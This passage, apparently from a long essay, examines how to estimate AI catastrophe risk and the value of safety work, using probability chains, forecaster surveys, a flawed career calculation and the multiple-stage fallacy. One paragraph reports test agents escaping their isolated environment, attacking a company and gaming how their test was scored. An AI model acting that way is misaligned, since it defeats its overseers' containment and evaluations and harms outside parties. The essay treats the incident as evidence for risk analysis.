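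0.8 × 0.10 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.96%.

But the researchers had already taken into account that AI might never arrive and that safeguards might work. The calculation applies both reductions again. If the researchers shared Salamon's view of the other links, their *f* was 0.10 ÷ (0.8 × 0.6), or about 0.21, and the correct product is

0.8 × 0.21 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 2.0%.

The error is worst for people who are optimistic about safeguards, since counting safeguards twice multiplies the result by 1 − *s*. With a 40% chance of safeguards, the result is 40% too low. With a 90% chance, it is ten times too low. (Copying the figure wrongly is a separate danger: a career calculation from April 2026, which the next section examines, misquoted its risk figure.)

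Recovering *f* this way depends on a guess about what the respondents thought of safeguards. Asking them about *f* directly would be better, but the question needs careful wording. Alexander describes conditional forecasting questions, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The equivalent question here would be "If nobody works on safety, how likely is a catastrophe?", but a correct answer to it could still be the wrong number for the chain.

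Suppose the danger is equally likely to be severe or slight, and AI without safeguards would kill us 90% of the time if it is severe and 10% of the time if it is slight. Suppose also that people would neglect safety only if the danger were slight. The correct answer to the question is then 10%, because neglect would mean the danger is slight. But the chain needs the probability of catastrophe if safeguards were missing for some unrelated reason, which is 50%. A better question would be "If all safety work stopped tomorrow because the money ran out, how likely would a catastrophe be?"

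A few published figures come closer to what the link requires. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts judged 24 risks, both under business as usual and with pragmatic mitigations. They thought 18 of the risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual, and that five still would with mitigations. Neither answer gives *f*, because business as usual includes existing safeguards and a million deaths was enough to count as catastrophic. But the study shows that experts can answer the question with and without safeguards. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) relays a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That estimate assumes political safeguards are absent but technical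 ones remain.

### Surveys and tournaments on catastrophe

FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the most elaborate attempt to get forecasters to agree on a figure. Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, describes 169 forecasters, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who worked through four stages over four months. (A later post by the institute reverses the two counts.) FRI rewarded them for accurate predictions and for giving reasons that persuaded other participants. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high.

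No one can score those answers yet, but the tournament also included questions about the near future. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). The institute has since said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

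These misses are evidence about arrival more than about failure. Someone who was wrong about when AI would master mathematics could still be right that AI is unlikely to kill everyone. No probability can exceed 1, so raising the arrival link while the others stay fixed could turn 0.38% into 10% only if the superforecasters had originally put arrival below 4%. Faster progress than they expected might change the other links too, because it leaves less time to prepare safeguards. Still, most of the disagreement is probably about what happens after AI arrives.

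In a later Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 people who disagreed about the risk searched for questions, answerable by 2030, that would do most to change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, even though the participants had talked to each other at length.

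The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel forecast the risk again in May and June 2026, this time defining a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts gave an AI-caused catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. An ensemble of four leading AI models gave 0.47%, 6% and 12.3% on similar questions.

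The panel's answers for separate scenarios are more useful for building a chain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's figure for 2100 is 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Rapid progress means AI that can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, which would satisfy most definitions of arrival. The 10% is therefore already conditional on arrival and only needs adjusting to remove the effect of safeguards. With Salamon's 40% chance of safeguards, *f* is 0.10 ÷ 0.6, or about 17%. It would be lower for extinction alone, because FRI's figure also counts disasters that kill a tenth of humanity.

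Published risk estimates from AI models get more attention than they deserve. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to the AI Impacts question. Their median matches the researchers' median, but this adds little evidence because the models probably learned from text that discusses earlier rounds of the same survey.

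Personal estimates by people at AI companies often omit a condition or lose one when others report them. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly, but its summary says "this decade", which leaves about four years instead of ten. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and named no date. His figure comes from a series of interviews. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that the organisers admit they found people through their own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented.

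### What the 2026 incidents add

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could game it. Pariser (2026) reports in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* that the leader of one AI lab said at a conference that autumn that the incident had substantially increased his concern that the labs would lose control.

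The incident is good evidence that agents pursuing an ordinary goal can do serious harm that nobody asked for, and can do it together. A donor who had put *f* near zero because they thought AI only does what people tell it to do should raise it. But the agents were pursuing a test score, and breaking into a company is very far from being able to kill everyone. The attack also happened despite a safeguard, the isolated environment, so it is at least as much evidence about the third link as about the second. And some people who already believed in an *f* of 0.1 may have expected an incident like this just as much as people who believed in 0.8, so it gives them little reason to change their minds.

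### Checking the total

An estimator who has chosen values for the first three links can check them against the total risk they imply. Anyone who uses Salamon's numbers to argue for a project has accepted the 38% chance that AI kills everyone (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6) along with them. That may be what they believe, but only 26% of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave even a 25% chance of an outcome that bad. A donor who would have said 10% if someone had asked directly has to change at least one link, and the choice of link makes an enormous difference:

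| What the donor changes | Total risk | Chain for current work | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 7.7% |
| Failure without safeguards, to 0.21 | 10% | 0.8 × 0.21 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 2.0% |
| Success of safeguards, to 0.84 | 10% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.84 × 0.3 | 16% |

Two donors can agree that the risk is 10% and differ by a factor of eight over how much current safety work matters. One thinks AI is mostly harmless, while the other thinks it is deadly but that people will probably deal with the danger in time, partly because of that work. A low published risk therefore doesn't prove that safety work achieves little, because the forecasters may have been counting on that work when they gave the figure.

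The check can also show that a set of numbers is inconsistent. With an arrival link of 0.8 and a 40% chance of safeguards, the total risk can't exceed 48%, even if every AI without safeguards is deadly. A donor who accepts Irving's 50% must therefore raise the arrival link or lower the chance of safeguards. This is easy to check when the separate steps are published, as in Joseph Carlsmith's staged estimate (covered in a later section), but Irving gives only a total, so readers have to guess what Irving thought about safeguards.

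## Estimating how much safeguards and one project change

Salamon's fourth link is the chance that current work is what saves us. It is hard to estimate directly, because the estimator has to name the cause of a success that hasn't happened yet. It is easier to imagine two futures, one with the project and one without it, and to estimate the chance of working safeguards in each. The third and fourth links then become a single difference:

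change in risk = P(arrival) × P(failure without safeguards) × (P(safeguards succeed with the project) − P(they succeed without it)).

Salamon put the chance of safeguards at 40% and credited current work with 30% of that, or 12 percentage points. Without current work, the chance would be 28%. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.8 × (0.40 − 0.28) = 0.0768, the same 7.7% as before.

"A 30% chance that current work saves us" sounds modest. Restating it as "Without the few people now working on this, humanity's chance of managing safeguards would fall from 40% to 28%" leaves the arithmetic unchanged but makes the claim easier to dispute, because a reader can ask what everyone else would be doing in the meantime. *Success without dignity*, for example, argues that we have a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the research fields focused on this danger hardly grow from here. Its baseline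 differs from Salamon's because it keeps everyone who already works on the problem. A donor to one project needs a third baseline, in which all work except that project continues.

A single project's effect is too small to find by estimating the chance of success with and without it and subtracting. If a thousand people work on safeguards and one more joins, the chance of success might rise from 40% to 40.001%, and no one can estimate either number that precisely. People therefore estimate the effect of something much larger, usually the whole field, and scale it down.

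### Dividing by headcount

The simplest way to scale down is to divide by the number of people. Jordan Taylor did this in a 2022 estimate of the value of a career in AI safety, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. For scenarios in which AI would go wrong by default and safety work could plausibly help, Taylor gave the research community a 10% chance of averting disaster, then divided by the expected number of researchers.

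A commenter objected that this gives the average effect of a researcher, but someone choosing a career needs the marginal effect. The chance that 500 people avert a disaster is probably much more than half the chance that 1,000 people do, because the first 500 take the most promising approaches. Suppose 500 people would have an 8% chance of averting it and 1,000 people would have a 10% chance. The 1,000 researchers contribute an average of 0.01 percentage points each, but the second 500 contribute an average of 0.004, and the thousandth person contributes less than that.

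Taylor accepted the point and added a correction that starts from an estimate of how much worse the chances would be if the field were half its size. That estimate is still guesswork, but most people can judge the effect of half the field more easily than the effect of one person.

Funders have the same problem. In May 2026, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, released a model for dividing donations among charitable funds. It estimates how much good each fund does with an extra dollar today and, separately, how quickly that amount falls as the fund receives more money. A fund with a strong record can be a poor choice for the next million dollars if it has already paid for its best ideas.

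### The doubling model

The commenter on Taylor's post also suggested a replacement for dividing by headcount, which is to assume that each doubling of total effort removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. As a formula,

R = R₀ × (1 − r)^log₂(E/E₀).

E₀ is the total effort without the project, R₀ is the risk at that level of effort, E is the total effort with the project, and r is the share of the risk that each doubling of effort removes. The exponent is the number of doublings from E₀ to E. If R₀ is 10% and r is 5%, doubling the effort lowers the risk to 9.5%, and a second doubling lowers it to about 9.0%.

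R₀ already includes the effect of existing safeguards, so a published risk estimate can go straight into the formula, without the correction required for the second link of Salamon's chain. The model also fits the difference formula. On Salamon's numbers, safeguards fail 60% of the time. If doubling the effort cuts that failure rate by a relative 5%, it falls to 57%, and P(safeguards succeed) rises from 0.40 to 0.43.

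One person or one grant is a tiny fraction of a doubling. If a project adds an amount ΔE, the number of doublings is log₂(1 + ΔE/E₀), which for small additions is close to (ΔE/E₀) ÷ ln 2, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling multiplies the risk by (1 − r), so a small part of a doubling lowers it by about −ln(1 − r) times that part. Putting the two together:

fall in risk ≈ R₀ × k × ΔE/E₀, where k = −ln(1 − r) ÷ ln 2.

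For r = 5%, k is 0.074, so one per cent more effort removes 0.074% of the risk. That is about a seventieth of the 5% removed by doubling effort, which is more than a hundredth because the first part of a doubling removes more risk than the last. The reduction from a given amount of added effort is inversely proportional to E₀, so the same researcher reduces the risk half as much in a field twice the size.

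| r, the share of risk removed per doubling | k | Fall in a 10% risk from 1% more effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 | 0.0014 points |
| 3% | 0.044 | 0.0044 points |
| 5% | 0.074 | 0.0074 points |
| 10% | 0.152 | 0.015 points |
| 20% | 0.322 | 0.032 points |

The commenter thought that 5–10% per doubling would give results similar to Taylor's, or slightly smaller. This is roughly right only because two changes offset each other. If the field grows from 10 people to 1,000, it doubles 6.6 times. At 5–10% per doubling, that growth removes between 29% and 50% of the risk, whereas Taylor credited the whole field with removing 10%. Keeping Taylor's 10% requires setting r at about 1.6% per doubling, and the thousandth researcher then reduces the risk by about a fifth as much as the average one.

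Real research doesn't follow such a smooth curve. Another commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that one brilliant person might get nowhere alone while a whole organisation of such people succeeds, in which case each extra researcher adds more than the last, up to some threshold. If the problem is extremely hard, the next few doublings of effort may do nothing, and if it is easy, existing effort may already be enough. The best defence of the smooth curve is that nobody knows where the threshold is. An estimator who thinks the necessary effort could be twice today's, or four times, or a hundred times, and spreads the probability fairly evenly over the doublings, will expect a similar gain from each. The curve then describes the estimator's uncertainty about the problem more than how research works. The formula also gives an impossible risk, above 100%, when effort is near zero.

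### What evidence there is for r

There is almost no evidence about the value of r. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, used 5% as the default in a career calculation and traced the framework to the comments on Taylor's post. He called r the number he was least confident about and said that nobody had measured it. Hilton (2022), in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, an overview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, judged the problem moderately tractable but noted that assessments vary enormously, which does little to narrow r down.

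Past risk estimates also can't show what the risk would have been with fewer safety researchers, because AI improved faster than almost anyone expected during the same years that the number of researchers grew quickly.

An estimator can at least check r, the proportion by which each doubling of effort cuts the failure rate, against other beliefs. Salamon's numbers imply that current work lowers the failure rate of safeguards from 72% to 60%, a cut of one sixth. If current work is half of all the effort that will ever go into the problem, removing it undoes one doubling, so r is about 17%. If r is really 5%, her figures are consistent only if current work is more than nine tenths of that total. It is therefore inconsistent to accept both Salamon's 30% and an r of 5% while expecting the field to grow a great deal.

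With so little evidence, it makes sense to calculate the result for several values. Raising the value from 1% to 10% makes the result about ten times larger.

### Replaceability

Both ways of scaling down treat the project's work as an addition to the field, but it may not be one. *Impact above Replacement* gives the standard example of someone who plans to save hundreds of lives as a doctor, when another doctor might have saved them anyway. It applies the same reasoning to grants and mentors' time, which go to someone else if one applicant drops out.

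A researcher's effect on a field depends partly on what their replacement does instead. Hazem overlooks this in concluding that anyone with an equally good replacement contributes nothing. Suppose a researcher takes a job and produces one unit of useful work a year. The runner-up would have produced 0.8 units in that job, but instead takes a less suitable one in the same field and produces 0.5. The field gets 1.5 units with the first researcher and 0.8 without, so the researcher's counterfactual effect is 0.7. If the runner-up leaves the field for good, the effect is only 0.2. An applicant could find out which is more likely by asking employers what happened to the people they nearly hired.

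Money works in a similar way. A grant that another funder would have made has no direct effect on the project, but it frees that funder's money, so the grant's value is the value of whatever the other funder spends the money on instead.

### A career calculation, link by link

Hazem was a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania who was deciding between working on AI safety and starting a company so he could give money away. He wanted a minimum estimate of the value of a safety career that would persuade his more sceptical friends, so he tried to choose cautious inputs. His calculation uses most of the ideas above, and it shows how hard it is for a reader to catch a mistake in a long chain of probabilities.

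The estimate begins with a 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe and an r of 5%. It then works out how much research the student would do. He assumed that a safety career ends when artificial general intelligence arrives, because AI then either solves the remaining problems or kills everyone. If the student graduates in May 2029 and AGI arrives around 2033, that leaves 3.6 years. He assumed that a new researcher is 0.3 times as productive as average for the first two years and 0.7 times for the next two, based partly on a study of Norwegian academics in which the less productive half produced 15% of the output. The student would therefore contribute 2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7, or about 1.7 years of average research, out of a total of roughly 15,000 for the field.

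He then assumed that only 30% of this would be a real addition, which he acknowledged was a judgement call. His evidence that new researchers aren't fully replaceable came from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, where applications grow 1.8-fold a year while the supply of working researchers grows 1.25-fold. Those figures could equally support the opposite conclusion, because if applicants are growing faster than places, a programme that loses one has more people to choose from.

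The last large number is 90 billion people at stake. Hazem assumed 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that humanity dies out for some reason other than AI. The expected number of future people is then 3.3 billion ÷ 0.02, or 165 billion. He gave an AI catastrophe a 50% chance of being permanent, which halves that to about 82 billion, and adding the 8 billion alive today makes roughly 90 billion. Finally, he valued each life at $4,000, about what the best global health charities spend to save one. (Conversion into money has its own section.)

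| Link | Input | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of AI catastrophe | 0.75% | 0.0075 |
| Share of that risk removed by the career | 0.074 × 1.7/15,000 | 6.3 in 100 million |
| Part that is a real addition | 30% | 1.9 in 100 million |
| People at stake | 90 billion | about 1,700 lives |
| Value at $4,000 a life | | $6.8 million |

Hazem's post gives $13.6 million, exactly twice as much, but the stated inputs don't produce that figure. Leaving out the 50% chance that the catastrophe is permanent would give about $13 million, so the calculator may have skipped that step, but this is a guess. The later steps follow from the $13.6 million. Hazem divided it by 0.74, because rapid AI progress could make some ordinary charity redundant, and then by 3.6 years. He concluded that a safety career is worth as much as giving $5.1 million a year to global health charities. With the corrected total,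 the answer is about $2.5 million a year.

One of his checks on the result is also wrong. According to the post, lowering r from 5% to 3% reduces the yearly figure from $5.1 million to $1 million. In the doubling model, the yearly figure is proportional to k, which falls from 0.074 to 0.044, so the figure should fall only to about $3 million.

A twofold error matters little to a student who could never give away $2.5 million a year. The choice of whom to count matters more. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the career saves about 150 lives in expectation, worth $600,000 in total.

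A few mild disagreements with Hazem's estimate are enough to reject a safety career, because its factors are multiplied together. A reader who halves the risk, the value of r, the 30% and the number of people divides the result by 16, which leaves about $160,000 a year. A successful founder might well give away more than that. Hazem argued instead that someone would have to hold several extreme views at once to reject a safety career, such as a risk below 0.38% or research that achieves almost nothing.

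### When the career ends

If AGI arrives two years earlier, in 2031, the career shrinks from 3.6 years to 1.6. The contribution shrinks proportionally more, by 72%, from 1.7 years of average research to 0.5, because the remaining years are the least productive.

A single end date also leaves out the possibility that the career never starts. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI could well outperform top experts before 2028, more than a year before Hazem expected to graduate. Suppose there is an even chance of that, and otherwise the career lasts eight years. By his own productivity figures, eight years are worth 5.2 years of average research, so the expected contribution is 2.6 years, more than the 1.7 he got from one date in the middle. (The field would also do more work in those eight years, which reduces the student's share of it.) A student facing those odds might look for something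 useful to do before graduating, since there is an even chance that they couldn't contribute afterward.

### The correction

The 0.75% risk was supposed to reflect the views of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record. In May 2026 one of its members commented on the post that the group's published figure was 25%, and that 0.75% was lower than the lowest individual forecast. A reader could have suspected a mistake earlier, because Samotsvety (2022) reported that almost all of its forecasters gave at least a 5% chance to AI taking power from humanity by 2070.

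The correction multiplies the first link, and every figure calculated from it, by 33. The $6.8 million becomes about $226 million, and Hazem's own $13.6 million would become about $450 million. The member also pointed out that Hazem had taken the 2033 arrival date from a Samotsvety forecast of January 2026 that doesn't exist. The group's real forecast was from January 2023, and the member considered it badly out of date.

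Hazem couldn't say where the 0.75% came from. He had used an AI model to find sources and thought he probably hadn't checked that number. He left the calculation unchanged, put a notice at the top of the post, and warned that other numbers were likely to be wrong too. He now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

The Samotsvety member was kinder, saying that the other inputs looked about right and that the original result still held as a conservative estimate. That is fair for the first link, because the mistake made the risk too low. But replacing 0.75% with 25% isn't quite right, because the 25% is the chance that misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people intended) takes over by 2100. A takeover might leave many people alive, while the 90 billion figure assumes that everyone dies and that humanity has an even chance of never recovering.

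### When the project makes things worse

Hazem's model doesn't allow for a career doing harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought this left out the main difficulty. He wrote that anyone who works on AI will have a large effect, and that "It's having the sign end up positive that is the hard part." He thought even worthless research is harmful because it distracts people, and that research presented as more successful than it is does more harm because it encourages people to believe that somebody has the problem under control.

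Michael Dickens, another commenter, believed that much past safety research had sped up AI development by making AI easier to turn into a commercial product. For example, a company can't sell a household robot that sometimes breaks its owner's arm. Research that prevents this makes the robot safer, but it also lets the company sell the robot and use the revenue to build a more powerful one. Dickens also suspected, less confidently, that work on today's models crowds out the long-term work that a superintelligence would require.

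If he is right, the simple difference formula isn't enough, because it assumes that the project changes only the chance of safeguards. The estimator has to compare the total risk with the project and without it. Take Salamon's numbers with a deadline of 2060, and suppose that current work, by making AI easier to sell, has raised the chance of arrival by then from 70% to 80%. The risk without current work is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.72, or 40.3%, and the risk with it is 38.4%. The benefit of current work falls from 7.7 percentage points to 1.9. If the chance of arrival without it would have been two in three, the benefit is zero. (The deadline exaggerates the harm somewhat. An AI that arrives in 2062 instead of 2058 falls outside the calculation but may be just as dangerous, though people would have had four more years to prepare.)

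Hazem replied that the model could account for harm. He suggested, for example, a 90% chance that safety work lowers the risk by 10% per doubling and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected reduction is then 8% instead of 10%. A third commenter, Mo Putera, pointed him to a model that already does something similar.

That model is an earlier one by Rethink Priorities, from 2023, which compares projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of human extinction. It runs 150,000 simulations, each with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs and a random outcome in which the project works, does nothing or backfires. For a small project on AI misalignment, the default chance of no effect is 96.4%. If there is an effect, it has a 70% chance of being good, so the overall probabilities are about 2.5% for a benefit and 1.1% for harm. By default, a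 backfire raises the risk by only 30% as much as a success would lower it, so the chance of harm removes about 13% of the expected value the project would otherwise have. It would remove 43% if a backfire were as large as a success, and all of it if a backfire were about 2.3 times as large.

For a megaproject costing billions of dollars, the default chance of no effect is slightly higher, at 97.3%. A reader of Rethink Priorities' announcement reasonably asked why, since more money should make both success and backfire more likely. Neither the difficulty of a problem nor the chance that other people would solve it anyway explains why spending more would make an effect of any kind less likely. Still, these defaults are placeholders that users can change, not measurements.

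The size of a backfire is the input to worry about. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, a 5% chance of raising it by 0.3 points, and otherwise no effect. Without the possibility of harm, the expected reduction is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 points. The harm subtracts 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 points, or three quarters of that value, although it is only a quarter as likely as the benefit. At a 7% chance of harm, the project does more harm than good on average, and nobody can tell a 5% chance from a 7% chance for something like this.

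The reply to Yudkowsky and Dickens is correct that harm can go into the model, but the numbers for harm are even less certain than r, and they can decide whether the result is positive or negative. Rethink Priorities found that when its simulations included a long future for humanity, even 150,000 of them weren't enough to settle whether the average result was positive or negative for projects that aim to prevent extinction. The average steadied only after billions of simulations. Rare, enormous results cause this instability, and running more simulations fixes it. But more simulations can't show whether the assumed 70% chance of a good effect was right.

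Dickens thought that nobody should start a career in AI safety without a theory of why past safety work was harmful and how to avoid repeating the harm, and that building this theory mattered more than adjusting the model. Donors have good reason to agree, because a single probability of harm for the whole field doesn't help them choose among projects. If the danger is commercialisation, theoretical work that no company can use is safer than work that makes the next product more reliable. If the danger is false reassurance, a project that publishes its failures is safer than one that announces breakthroughs. A donor can ask an applicant about both dangers before entering any numbers in the model.

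Some donors also give more weight to doing harm than to failing to do good. Rethink Priorities' 2026 model includes eight attitudes to risk, from plain expected value to heavy extra weight on avoiding harm. Its developers noted that a very cautious donor who gives even 1% weight to effects more than 500 years away might avoid some funds that aim to prevent global catastrophes, because their chance of raising the risk of extinction is too high. In the small example, a donor who counts harm double gets 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01 and would turn the project down.

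## How splitting a question into stages biases the answer

Suppose that making AI safe is either hard or easy, with even odds, and nobody can tell which. If it is hard, AI without safeguards causes a catastrophe 90% of the time, and people build working safeguards 10% of the time. If it is easy, the figures are 10% and 90%. Averaged over the two cases, the chance of a catastrophe without safeguards is 50%, and so is the chance that people build working safeguards. Multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance that safeguards avert a catastrophe.

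The true chance is 9%, since it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in the hard case and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in the easy case. The 25% estimate is wrong because it uses the average success rate over all worlds instead of the rate in worlds where AI would fail without safeguards. Nine in ten of those worlds are hard, so the correct success rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, and the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.18 = 9%.

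The same mistake makes the risk look too small:

| Outcome | Multiplying the averages | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI is harmless even without safeguards | 50% | 50% |
| Safeguards avert a catastrophe | 25% | 9% |
| Safeguards fail and there is a catastrophe | 25% | 41% |

The error would be smaller in Salamon's chain because her second link, that AI without safeguards would kill us, is already 80% likely. Learning that it is true should change our other estimates much less than learning that something 5% likely is true. Suppose there is a two-in-three chance that the problem is hard. AI without safeguards then kills us 95% of the time if the problem is hard and 50% of the time if it is easy, while safeguards succeed 20% and 80% of the time, respectively. These figures average out to her 0.8 and 0.4. But in the cases where AI without safeguards would kill us, safeguards succeed only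 32.5% of the time, which lowers the final product from 7.7% to 6.2%.

The last link, how much credit the project deserves, needs the same care. In the 50–50 example, learning that AI is dangerous raises the probability of the hard case to 90%, but learning that safeguards worked anyway lowers it back to 50%. If the problem was easy, other people would probably have solved it without the project, so an estimator who pictures only the hard case will give the project too much credit.

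### Trump's six stages

Forgetting to condition each stage's probability on success in the earlier stages can also make the product far too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. In the part of his article reprinted in HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), Silver explained that 2% is what you get if Trump has a 50% chance of surviving each of the race's six stages, from the early free-for-all to a possible fight at the party convention. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%.

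By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's method gave him a 50% chance at each of the remaining two, or 25% overall, while prediction markets gave him about 75%. Yudkowsky used the case to explain the multiple-stage fallacy, his term for reaching a falsely low probability by splitting an event into many stages. *Multiple stage fallacy*, the entry on the reference site Arbital that presents his account, says Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance. The more likely error was to think that Trump, after winning four stages, would still have only even odds at each of the last two.

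Yudkowsky blames three habits. One is that people update too little on the earlier stages, even when they know they should use conditional probabilities, because it is hard to imagine being surprised four times and then reason as if you really had been.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose Silver had considered two theories of the race. On one, which he thought 80% likely, party insiders choose the nominee, and Trump has a 40% chance at each stage. On the other, which he thought 20% likely, the polls are a good guide, and Trump has a 90% chance at each. His chance of passing the first stage is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 50%, just as Silver had it. But his chance of passing all six is

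0.8 × 0.4⁶ + 0.2 × 0.9⁶ = 11%,

about seven times what six halves give. After four wins, the insider theory would be only about 13% likely, and Trump's chance of passing the last two stages would be 72%, close to the market price.

People who split a question into stages also tend to ignore other routes to the outcome. Trump, for example, avoided the fight in Silver's last stage by winning enough delegates before the convention. An event tree or fault tree can include such routes, but a single chain leaves them out.

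Finally, people prefer middling probabilities. If the right probability for each of six stages is 90%, the product is 53%. Someone who thinks 90% sounds overconfident and writes 80% each time gets 26%. In March, the market gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination, which corresponded to roughly an 80% chance of getting enough delegates and a 90% chance of then surviving the convention. Those estimates might have sounded reckless without a market price to support them. Anyone who wants a low answer can also lower the product by adding more stages.

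Multiplication may not have been Silver's main problem, however. The reprinted passage relies on the view, known from the book *The Party Decides*, that parties look for a reliable and electable nominee and would go to great lengths to stop someone like Trump. Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors*, by a rival forecaster, says that commitment to this view made it hard for analysts to accept what the polls showed. Someone equally committed to it could have put Trump at 2% directly, without any stages. Silver later conceded that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reported, but that doesn't show which mistake was responsible.

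### In defence of stages

Yudkowsky concluded that people should abandon the method, which he called "a doomed methodology". His other main example was a post by the blogger Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people who have died in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman had listed the things that would have to go right and multiplied their probabilities.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier ones, and had said so in a footnote. He saw scanning the frozen body as the main route to revival. He gave the obvious alternative, repairing the body, less than a 0.1% chance, so leaving it out would barely change the result. He wanted cryonics to work and was not a sceptic looking for a low number. He had also decided what probability would make him sign up before he did the calculation.

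He did admit to one error in his first version, which had so many categories labelled "other" that together they gave a 75% chance of failure for reasons he hadn't named. He fixed this in the later version. He also agreed that it is very hard to fully absorb three or four imaginary surprises, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

Kaufman defends the method in general by pointing out that businesses use it all the time. An online store estimates what share of visitors will click on a product, what share of those will start an order, and what share of *those* will pay. Kaufman says such estimates do much better than guessing the overall rate. But the store can measure each share among people who have actually passed the earlier steps. Someone estimating AI risk has no such people to count and has to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Kaufman's examples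 support the undisputed point that multiplying works when the conditional probabilities are good.

The multiplication rule holds for any number of stages, as other defenders of the method point out. If a staged estimate is wrong, either some of its probabilities are wrong or it leaves out a route to the outcome. A critic who only calls the estimate a "multiple-stage fallacy" hasn't yet identified a mistake in it. Kaufman also noted that Yudkowsky had offered just two examples of failure, one of which Kaufman rejected. Two examples aren't enough to tell how often staged estimates are too low, or whether direct guesses are better.

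The method can also push a probability too high. Suppose someone lists ten ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe and gives each a modest 5%. If the ways are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the right figure for each was 1%, the total should have been about 10%. Splitting up time has the same effect. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, imagines asking whether humanity survives superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. A 99% chance of surviving each year sounds safe, but it implies about a 63% chance that humanity doesn't survive all hundred years.

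### Experiments on conjunctions and unpacking

Psychologists have found errors in both directions. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, a paper on the *conjunction fallacy*, the error of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. They described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

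Professional forecasters did no better. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and another for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The answers averaged 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the combination seem more likely.

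In an earlier experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, which the same two psychologists described in 1974, people could bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. They preferred this to betting on a single red draw from a bag that was half red. But the chance of seven in a row is 0.9⁷, or 48%, so the single draw, at 50%, was the better bet. People who judge a long sequence as a whole tend to overestimate its probability, which is a reason to write the stages down. A vivid account of how AI takes over the world has many steps, and the added detail might make a reader more likely to believe it.

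In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students to estimate the probability of different causes of death for a randomly chosen American. The students' average estimate for natural causes was 58%, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, judging each one separately raised the total from 32% to 53%. Fewer than one death in ten was actually unnatural, so splitting up the causes improved the estimate for natural deaths but worsened the one for unnatural deaths.

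Their explanation was that people compare how much support they can think of for each possibility. If s(A) is the support for A, then

judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

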